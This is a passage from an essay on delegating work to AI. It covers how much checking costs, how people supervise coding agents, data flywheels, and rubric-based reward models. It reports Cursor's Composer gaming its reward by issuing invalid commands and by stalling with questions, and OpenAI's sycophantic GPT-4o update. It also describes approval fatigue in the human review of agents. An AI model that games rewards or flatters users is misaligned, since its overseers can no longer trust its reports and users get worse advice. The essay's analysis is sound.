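Agents also make V harder to report. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long either task had taken. A developer who supervises three agents for an hour has spent one hour, but honest reports for each task could easily add up to more.

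METR's March 2026 study of merge decisions came close to measuring V/M. Maintainers recorded how long they took to review each pull request and how long they would need to write a proper version from scratch, but the published results include neither set of times. The times would be useful because the same person supplied both for the same job, although the writing time would be an estimate. They would also apply only to experts on that code. Outside contractors were far slower than maintainers at fixing METR's own software, but they may not be slower at reviewing fixes by the same factor, so their V/M could differ.

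### Timestamps on code reviews

Companies already record when someone opens, reviews and merges each pull request, so researchers can study far more work than they could film. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

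The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. In their main estimate, which removes changes that affected the whole company in the same month, He and colleagues associate developers' own use of AI with an increase by a factor of about 1.46. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

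The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, which roughly doubled the load per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Timestamps cannot show whether a reviewer read the code carefully or only glanced at it before approving it without comment. The company may still have done more careful reviewing overall. If the number of pull requests tripled while the share with comments fell from 39% to 21%, the number with comments rose by about 60%.

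Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to finish than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This is elapsed time, which includes hours when the reviewer was asleep or doing other work. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 114 hours from first commit to finish, far longer than anyone spent reading one. Elapsed time could therefore have grown even if each reviewer spent less time reading.

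The usual signs of trouble stayed roughly flat. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Compared with other changes, AI-authored changes were not followed by a higher ratio of bug fixes to new features from the same author. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but these measures would miss bugs that nobody had noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects.

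A short closing time can also mislead, because a pull request may close without being reviewed. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines, pull requests that people made with AI closed faster on average than those made by people or AI alone, but most of them closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares review rates in the open-source projects of 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may be responsible for much of it.

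Pull request counts also don't show how much finished software reaches users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At 180%, activity per release would have more than doubled (2.8 / 1.3). Slow checking could be one reason for the gap, since code must pass review before release. But teams may also have put more changes into each release or written code that nobody needed, so the gap doesn't measure checking time.

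### Hundreds of proofs at once

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned the others might contain errors. With a complete Lean proof, a mathematician mainly has to check the formal statement instead of following the whole argument.

In mathematics, V/M can be very low while the queue of proofs waiting to be checked is very long. Suppose a proof would take a specialist two years to find and one month to check. V/M is then only about 0.04, so delegation looks extremely attractive. But the specialist can check only 12 such proofs a year, and if the model produces hundreds, most will wait. Reading 722 manuscripts at an average of 20 hours each would take 14,440 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. These durations are invented,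 but they illustrate why people could delegate mathematics early and still be slow to rely on the results.

### Mistakes that are harder to spot

As models improve, they make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to recognise. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's written justification helps a reader judge its answer. Raters saw a question and an answer, sometimes with the model's reasoning, and decided whether the answer was correct.

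Simple accuracy would be a poor measure of this. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time. The researchers therefore divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the justification. Their score is the average share of correct judgments with the justification across the groups:

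v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄).

A rater who accepts everything judges two groups perfectly and gets the other two entirely wrong, for a score of 0.5.

Across seven models and five sets of mathematical and factual questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores, with most of the loss on wrong answers. One small model, Tulu3.1-8B, was trained towards preferred answers to school arithmetic problems and other questions. Before that training, raters shown its justifications recognised 71.7% of the wrong arithmetic answers they had missed without them. Afterwards, they recognised 60.2%.

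Part of this decline might come from the questions rather than the writing. A better model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes are on harder ones, where any reader would struggle. Grouping answers by how well raters did without the justification reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The raters in the main results were also AI models. In a small study with people, 19 students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgments out of 152. The study gives little reason to think the justifications helped, but it is too small to show that they did harm.

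Zhu and colleagues studied the share of errors a check catches and did not time anyone. That share can fall while V stays the same. A reader might then have to spend longer to catch as many errors as before, so V/M would rise even though the model had become more accurate. Adding information helped, such as pointing out where the model's other attempts at a mathematics problem disagreed, or marking factual claims that a stronger model had judged false. Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not reliably help.

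### The missing measurements

None of these studies measured all three of checking time, manual time and the share of errors caught for the same finished piece of delegated work. None repeated its timings with successive models, so they can't show whether V/M is rising or falling. The two sets of screen recordings cover different kinds of task. They come from 2022 and 2025, before developers commonly left agents to work alone for hours.

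The gap in the evidence is larger outside software. None of these studies timed a lawyer checking a contract or an accountant checking accounts. In the earlier example, the clinician's recorded time combined making the diagnosis with checking the AI's answer.

Researchers could measure all three quantities by asking some lawyers to draft a contract and others to check an AI's draft with known faults. If drafting took eight hours, a two-hour check (V/M = 0.25) might catch half of the faults and a six-hour check (V/M = 0.75) might catch 90%. Which check a client should pay for would depend on how much harm the remaining faults could do.

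## Delegation that goes ahead without checking

Premise 2 depends on people waiting to delegate work until checking it is practical. But the directors could pass the AI's Brazilian strategy to the board without spending two days checking it. If most people behave like this, work that is hard to check will be delegated just as soon, but with more errors getting through.

Unverified delegation means using a result without a check that could catch its likely errors. A director who only skims the strategy for spelling mistakes has still delegated it unverified. Skipping a check is unwise when it meets the earlier condition for a worthwhile check, V < qd(L − R), where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the share of errors caught and L is the loss from an uncaught error. People skip checks for at least four reasons, which involve different terms of this condition.

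| Reason | What it means for the condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are cheap | L is small | Someone asks for a film to watch tonight |
| Someone else bears them | L is large, but not for the person deciding | A consultant sends a client unchecked market figures |
| The AI has a good record | q is small | A backgammon expert accepts TD-Gammon's move |
| The user can't tell | d is small, or the user underestimates q | A tenant gets a fluent but wrong answer about eviction law |

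Skipping the check is reasonable when errors do little harm, and often when the AI has a good record. The consultant may also be acting in his own interest, as in the models by Huang and colleagues and by Catalini and colleagues, but the client bears the consequences. The tenant either doesn't know the risk or can't reduce it. A survey that only counts how many people skip checks can't distinguish these cases.

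### How people supervise coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve each command or file change, though they could turn on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

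Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving individual actions to monitoring the work.

Monitoring an agent can catch more mistakes than approving each of its steps. A new user fixing the billing bug might read and approve forty commands one by one, although a single command rarely shows whether the repair will work. An experienced user might let the agent run without approvals, watch the test results and stop it when it starts rewriting the refund code. She can also review the finished repair before using it, but approval records don't show that review.

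The interruption figures are weaker evidence of careful monitoring than they first appear. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had enough help. If experienced users have longer turns, they have more time to interrupt in each one, so their rate per minute may not have risen. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic notes that these users may be attempting harder tasks.

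Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. People did not supervise harder tasks more closely, and approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, so errors in much of the unsupervised activity may be easy to undo, provided somebody notices them.

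Later data give more reason to doubt that users check what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. The high approval rate is weak evidence of this, since most commands are safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they may have been saving their attention for decisions where reading a page could prevent an hour of wasted work.

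An experiment in the same article tested whether people notice an unsafe command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

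Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working on a practice system, with nothing of their own at risk, so programmers may be more careful with their own code. Even so, having a person click "approve" does not necessarily catch errors, and a company that counts those clicks as human oversight could be delegating a lot of work unverified without knowing it.

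### Distrust without checking

Some developers skip checks even when they don't fully trust AI. Sonar (2026) asked more than 1,100 developers separately about trust and checking. 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Even if the 4% who fully trusted the code were all among the 52% who didn't always check it, that leaves 48% who didn't fully trust the code and still sometimes committed it unchecked.

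Sonar sells software for checking code, so it benefits if people believe there is a gap. Its question also makes the gap look large, because a developer who checks nine changes out of ten doesn't "always" check. Tests or a colleague may also catch an error after the code is committed but before it is released. The effort of checking plausibly explains part of the gap, since 38% of the developers said AI-generated code took more effort to review than a colleague's.

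Figures for office workers are less reliable. Vidmar (2026), in *Anthropic Turned Off the Human Reviewer. Its Own Numbers Explain Why*, writes that 69% of AI users pass on work they haven't fully verified and 41% sometimes couldn't explain it if asked. These numbers come from a newsletter, and "fully verified" is a high standard that much human work wouldn't meet either.

### Experiments with planted errors

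Unlike a survey, an experiment with an AI assistant set up to give wrong answers can show whether people would have caught an error if they had looked. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents. Checking that answer takes seconds, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

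In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. For each puzzle, the chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
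|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, and it includes the puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. People with access to the chatbot were also 11.7 percentage points more confident in their answers, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

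Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a second experiment with 485 people, those with no time limit followed wrong advice 74.6% of the time, and those with 30 seconds per puzzle followed it 72.3% of the time. A third experiment, with 450 people, gave half of them immediate feedback on their answers and a 20-cent bonus for correct ones. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised rejection of wrong advice from 20% to 42%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback, and even with both, people accepted most of the wrong advice.

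*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied the feedback separately. People answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much the AI's record affected people's willingness to follow it.

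When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an AI that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%. The questions were hard enough that an earlier group had answered only 47% correctly, about the same as guessing between the two options. Without feedback, people never saw the AI's mistakes, so they could not learn from experience that it was unreliable.

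People also need to know which answers to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people checked right and wrong AI answers about equally often when the answers gave no indication of uncertainty. When the AI's uncertainty about the whole answer was visible, 51% reported searching the internet after a wrong answer and 40% after a right one, so about half of the wrong answers still went without a search. Showing uncertainty word by word made no detectable difference.

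All of these experiments used short questions and low stakes. A lawyer preparing a case has more time, more expertise and more to lose.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier cases. AI models sometimes invent a case with a plausible name and number. Anyone with access to a legal database can usually discover in a minute or two that the case doesn't exist, yet invented citations have repeatedly reached judges, so people don't always check even when checking is quick.

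Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on content that an AI had made up. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill AI reports that it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. It gained an average of almost 90 cases a month in the second half of 2025 and has gained about 150 a month since.

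The count doesn't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many people used AI and checked its citations properly. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. It generally includes only cases in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on made-up material, so it misses errors nobody noticed. Part of the growth may come from wider use of AI and from judges and opponents looking harder. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains all of the growth, because closer scrutiny should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024.

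Most of the American cases came from people representing themselves rather than lawyers, according to Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford Law School (quoted in Willison, 2025). These people may not know that an AI can invent a case, or how to look one up. A check that takes a lawyer a minute may be slow or expensive for them, or they may not know it exists.

Lawyers know how to look up a case, so they must have other reasons for not checking. One may be that the AI's record looks better than it is. Suppose an AI invents one citation in 100. A lawyer who checks five will find nothing wrong about 95% of the time, but a filing with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one invented case. Checking all 30 at two minutes each would take an hour, which is little compared with the possible harm to the client. Citations from specialist software also need checking.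 UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

The quick check also catches only some of the errors. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type of error, but false quotations and misrepresented precedents were also frequent. Somebody has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument.

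### When people wait for a check

Premise 2 is most plausible when whoever decides to delegate knows that the AI is unreliable, would lose a lot from a mistake and couldn't easily undo it. A hospital deciding whether an agent may order medicines probably meets these conditions. But someone who wants a legal argument can ask a chatbot without anyone's permission, and the court cases show that many people use the answer without checking it.

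Anthropic's records are consistent with people holding back somewhat on delegation where work is hard to check. Among customers building on its models, software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic suggests that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance because checking takes more effort there. But programmers were also the first to build agents, and models are especially good at programming, so these figures can't isolate the effect of checking.

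Liability has not been enough to restore checking of court filings. A lawyer who cites an invented case risks a penalty and public embarrassment, yet the number of such incidents has kept rising. Liability may still have some effect, since there might have been many more incidents without it. Some courts are making the duty to check more explicit. UNC Law Library describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This could remind people to check, or it could become another prompt that they approve without reading.

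Visible failures work better in the experiments, provided people see them soon and can connect them to the AI's advice. A programmer whose billing repair breaks refunds may hear about it the same afternoon and run more tests next time. The directors who approved the Brazilian strategy may wait three years to see it fail, then blame the exchange rate. Where checking is hardest, people may delegate early and keep using bad results because they rarely get the feedback that would teach them to wait.

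## Whether delegated work produces data that improves the models

After an agent repairs the billing bug, the company that runs the agent may have a record of the instructions, the agent's commands, the test results and the finished code. It may also learn whether the programmer kept the repair or later undid it. Premise 3 is that such records improve later models, which attract more work of the same kind and so produce more records. If this happens mainly in fields where work is easy to check, those fields will pull further ahead each year.

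### From a finished task to a better model

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes one round of a data flywheel as four steps. The developer collects data with the current model, curates it, trains on it, and accepts the new model only if it does well on a separate test. A company that sells agents also needs its customers to delegate more when the model improves.

| Step | Billing bug | Brazilian strategy |
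|---|---|---|
| A customer delegates a task | The agent leaves its commands and code | The agent leaves its searches and forty pages |
| The record gains an outcome signal | The tests pass and the programmer keeps the repair | A director likes the document, and sales figures arrive in three years |
| The AI company selects records and trains | It can drop repairs that failed | It has little basis for choosing |
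| It tests the new model | It runs the model on other bugs overnight | It pays experts to compare strategies |
| The better model attracts more work | Programmers soon notice fewer failures | Directors may notice no difference |

Easy verification doesn't affect whether a task leaves a record, but it helps at every later step. The survey finds that data flywheels have worked best "where success can be detected cheaply", because a robot can then label its own experience.

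The check only has to be cheap for the AI company. A programmer who reads a suggested line of code before accepting it checks it for her own reasons, and the company gets the result at almost no cost. Delegation can therefore turn people's checking into a training signal, even where no automatic checker exists.

### What compounding means

Compounding means that a gain in capability causes a larger gain later. Use can produce compounding only if u and s are both positive, where u is the extra use that each additional point of capability brings, and s is the amount that each extra unit of use adds to the next gain. If both stay constant, each gain is 1 + su times the one before. If either is zero, use does not speed up progress.

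In this invented example, models start with a score of 20 at both market strategies and bug repairs. They gain 4 points a year at strategies and 8 at repairs, because repairs have an automatic checker. People also delegate repairs more readily, so the percentage of repairs they delegate equals the model's score, while for strategies it is half the score. Without a loop from delegated work back to training, this extra delegation doesn't affect the models' gains. With the loop, every percentage point of repairs delegated above the initial 20% adds 0.2 points to the original 8-point gain the next year, so each year's gain at repairs is 1.2 times the last.

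| Year | Strategies | Repairs, no loop | Gap | Repairs, with loop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 | 28 | 4 | 28 | 4 |
| 2 | 28 | 36 | 8 | 37.6 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 | 12 | 49.1 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 36 | 52 | 16 | 62.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 79.5 | 39.5 |

The gap widens with or without the loop, so a widening gap is not evidence of compounding. It grows by 4 points every year without the loop and by an increasing amount each year with it. After two years the two cases differ by only 1.6 points, which benchmark noise could easily hide. The loop must also weaken eventually, because people can't delegate more than all of their repairs.

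Even an accelerating gap could have another cause, such as a developer spending more on computing each year. An AI company could measure s by training two copies of a model with equal computing power, one on records from a million customers and the other on records from a hundred thousand. It could measure u by giving the better copy to a random half of its customers and seeing how much more they delegate than the other half. It would then have to repeat both measurements in a field without a checker.

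### Cursor's live training

The code editor Cursor uses a model called Tab to predict a programmer's next edit and suggest it. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on whether people accept its suggestions.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

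0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15.

Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher accept rate. If programmers had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 253 of 790. They would see far fewer unwanted suggestions, which is a real improvement, but the number they accept would barely change. The figures mostly show that the model learned when not to make a suggestion.

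The training method also needs responses to suggestions from the current model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect new responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. More customers give it a larger batch each time, but old responses don't accumulate into a more valuable dataset for this training.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its agent model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a randomised comparison for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are Cursor's own figures, published without margins of error. They give only the total change, so they can't show whether later rounds brought larger gains than earlier ones.

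Composer also found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are less likely to go unnoticed with real users than in a simulation, but monitoring, rather than users, caught the second one.

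Most of Composer's training still happens in simulated coding environments. Live training mainly corrects for what the simulations miss. Jackson and colleagues say the person using the agent is the hardest part to simulate.

Cursor says it has since trained a larger model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, using trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) of user data that record how programmers and agents work. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much this data helped without a comparison model that lacked it. The later Grok 4.7 doesn't settle the question, because Cursor built it on a larger base model and trained it for longer.

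Cursor also promotes Grok 4.5 for finance and legal work. If records of programming help a model with contracts, the loop will improve models in both fields, and the gap between the fields will grow more slowly than in the illustration.

### More use or better use of data

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, learns from more than whether programmers accept its suggestions. The system waits until the programmer has finished with a piece of code, then treats whatever she left there as the answer the model should have given. Another model shortens these answers and filters out bad examples before training.

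The acceptance rate within Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Among outside users, the trained model's acceptance rate was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for the earlier model. Both results are self-reported.

But growing use did not cause the gains. The main training set stayed at 50,000 examples while the developers improved how they extracted, filtered and mixed the data. More than 10,000 programmers were each sending an average of 273 requests a day, at least 2.7 million in total, so Tencent already had far more data than it used. Dong and colleagues predict that a better model will attract more users and so produce more data, but they did not measure this effect.

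In a separate test on Python code, the model's output came closer to the reference answers as the number of examples rose from 30,000 to 200,000, with no sign of a limit. But the increase was less than sevenfold, and the score measured similarity in wording, not whether the code worked.

Returns from more data can shrink even if they never reach a limit. Suppose each doubling of a company's data adds 2 points to its model's score, and the company starts with a million records and gains another million every year. The first year's records double the total and add 2 points, but the next three years add only about 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 points. Data from use would have to double the total every year to keep the gains constant, and grow even faster to make them compound.

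Meta has used data from deployed models to improve later ones in a field with no automatic checker, conversation with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much those users engaged with them.

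One of Meta's experiments isolates the value of recent use. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on recent conversations produced 10.6% more engagement per active user. This is good evidence that s can be positive, and it comes from a field that should fall behind if premise 3 is true.

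The gains did not grow steadily, though. Version 11 raised engagement per active user by 18.2%, version 12 lowered it by 2.9%, and version 14 raised it by 11.2%. Engagement is also a poor measure of quality, since people may talk longer to a character that flatters them. Meta used ratings from trained annotators as its main reward because users' reactions were too noisy. Nie and colleagues found that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or saying good night. A model rewarded directly for thumbs-up could learn to produce more pleasantries.

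### When approval rewards the wrong thing

Coding companies have the same difficulty in a milder form. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally designed Copilot to get the highest possible acceptance rate for its suggestions. GitHub realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it also began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. GitHub reports that a newer model raised that count by 20%.

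In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

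OpenAI's tests did not stop the release of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user results. It completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

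OpenAI didn't claim that the thumbs data alone caused the problem, but the episode still shows why having many responses is not enough. If directors approved 80% of good market strategies and 85% of bad ones that matched what they already believed, a model trained on their approval would learn to agree with them. Collecting more approvals would only teach it to do so more reliably. Premise 3 could then hold for delegation but not for capability, because a more agreeable model might attract more work while giving worse advice.

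Programmers can also approve bad work, but they soon have a reason to change their minds if the code doesn't run. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on this pressure to produce working code. Even then, the code a programmer keeps may be a hurried workaround, which the model would learn as if it were the best answer.

### Records that companies cannot use

A bank might allow an agent to work on its software only if the contract forbids the AI company from training on the code. The AI company would then earn money from the work but get no training data. Dong and colleagues say that live records need thorough anonymisation to protect privacy and a company's private methods. The more a record reveals about how an expert works, the more likely its owner is to want to keep it private.

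Recent incidents may make customers more cautious. Playtech.ro's *Grok Build a încărcat codul complet al utilizatorilor în cloud*, citing The Verge, reports that SpaceXAI's coding tool Grok Build uploaded whole projects, including their past versions, to the company's cloud storage. An independent researcher found that it did this even when users had opted out of having their data kept for training. The company turned the uploads off, and Elon Musk promised to delete the data. The report doesn't show that anybody trained a model on the data.

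SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). While the deal was under way, Cursor's staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training (The Information, *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*), though the investigation alone does not prove that it had.

The most useful records may also belong to a different company from the one that made the model. Cursor, now called Grok Build, offers OpenAI's models. OpenAI announced in August that it would end this arrangement, but later agreed to continue it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI receives the requests, but programmers keep or delete the results in an editor that SpaceX owns. If a better OpenAI model brings in more programmers, SpaceX is better placed than OpenAI to see what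 they do with the model's output.

### Loops without customers

A developer can run much of the loop without customers. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a cycle in which a computer-use model attempts tasks, and its developers filter the attempts and train the next version on them. *CUA-Master* (2026) reports gains of more than 25 points on two computer-use benchmarks from repeating this kind of cycle. Demonstrations had almost stopped helping on simpler tasks, but a final stage of reinforcement learning added about 15 points on each of two harder benchmarks.

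The gains were larger when stronger models labelled the data for the next round, and limited when each version labelled the data for its own successor. Much of the progress therefore seems to have come from skill that a stronger model already had.

Developers can also simulate users. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a method that models user behavior from real conversations with coding agents, then uses the simulated users to generate training data. Jackson and colleagues warn that simulated users introduce errors, which is why Cursor values live responses. But a developer that can buy good environments and simulate users passably well depends less on delegation for its data.

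Revenue from delegated work also pays for those environments, and money moves between fields more easily than data does. A company that earns most of its revenue from coding agents can spend the profits on more coding environments, as Karpathy's account suggests, or on lawyers to grade contracts. The revenue strengthens a field's lead only if the company spends it on that field.

### AI that speeds up AI research

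A different loop could run inside the AI companies. If agents write training software and run experiments, researchers may build better models sooner, and those models can take over more of the research. This loop doesn't depend on customers' records, and much of the work is programming, which agents can test as they go.

The parts of research that agents do badly limit how much the gains from delegation can compound. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent on engineering and 40 on choosing what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 46 days. Even if the engineering took no time, the project would still take 40. Judgment was the agents' weak point in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, so it may already be a larger obstacle than engineering.

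Faster AI research would also not necessarily favour checkable fields. Agents could build many new coding environments, and adding environments brought the largest gains in the scaling experiments by He, Chen and colleagues. But agents could also help researchers find better ways to train models on medical or legal advice, and a better base model might improve performance in all these fields at once. Evidence of compounding by field would have to show that speeding up AI research increased yearly progress more in checkable fields than elsewhere. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues did not make this comparison.

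## Training on learned verifiers where no automatic checker exists

To improve AI's judgment, developers need to train models on work that no automatic checker can score, such as the Brazilian strategy. GRPO needs only a numerical score for each attempt, which a learned verifier can supply. Premise 4 is that training on these scores is weaker than training against an automatic checker, and will remain so.

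### From preferences to rubrics

One kind of learned verifier is a preference model. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers train a model to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people chose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The preference model can then score new answers without human input. But it gives no reasons for its scores, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models tend to pick up superficial features of answers, such as length or formatting.

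Developers can also prompt a general language model to act as a judge. The model can write out its reasoning before it gives a score, often from 1 to 10. The reasoning makes a strange score easier to investigate, but the difference between a 6 and a 7 has no fixed meaning.

A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of separate criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to educational testing in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Some rubrics grade several qualities on a scale, while others reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. The criteria can come from the task's instructions, professional standards or faults in earlier answers.

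### Marking two medical answers

A patient has been taking ibuprofen for back pain and asks a chatbot whether to continue, because his stools have turned black. This can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. Gunjal and colleagues give each criterion a weight of 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional and 0.9 if it describes a pitfall to avoid. A judge marks each criterion c as 1 or 0, and the reward is

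r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

The table applies these weights to an invented rubric and two invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that black stools can mean bleeding | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tells the patient to get medical help urgently | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises him to stop taking ibuprofen | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions harmless causes, such as iron tablets | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
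| Avoids suggesting aspirin instead | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74** | **2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74** |

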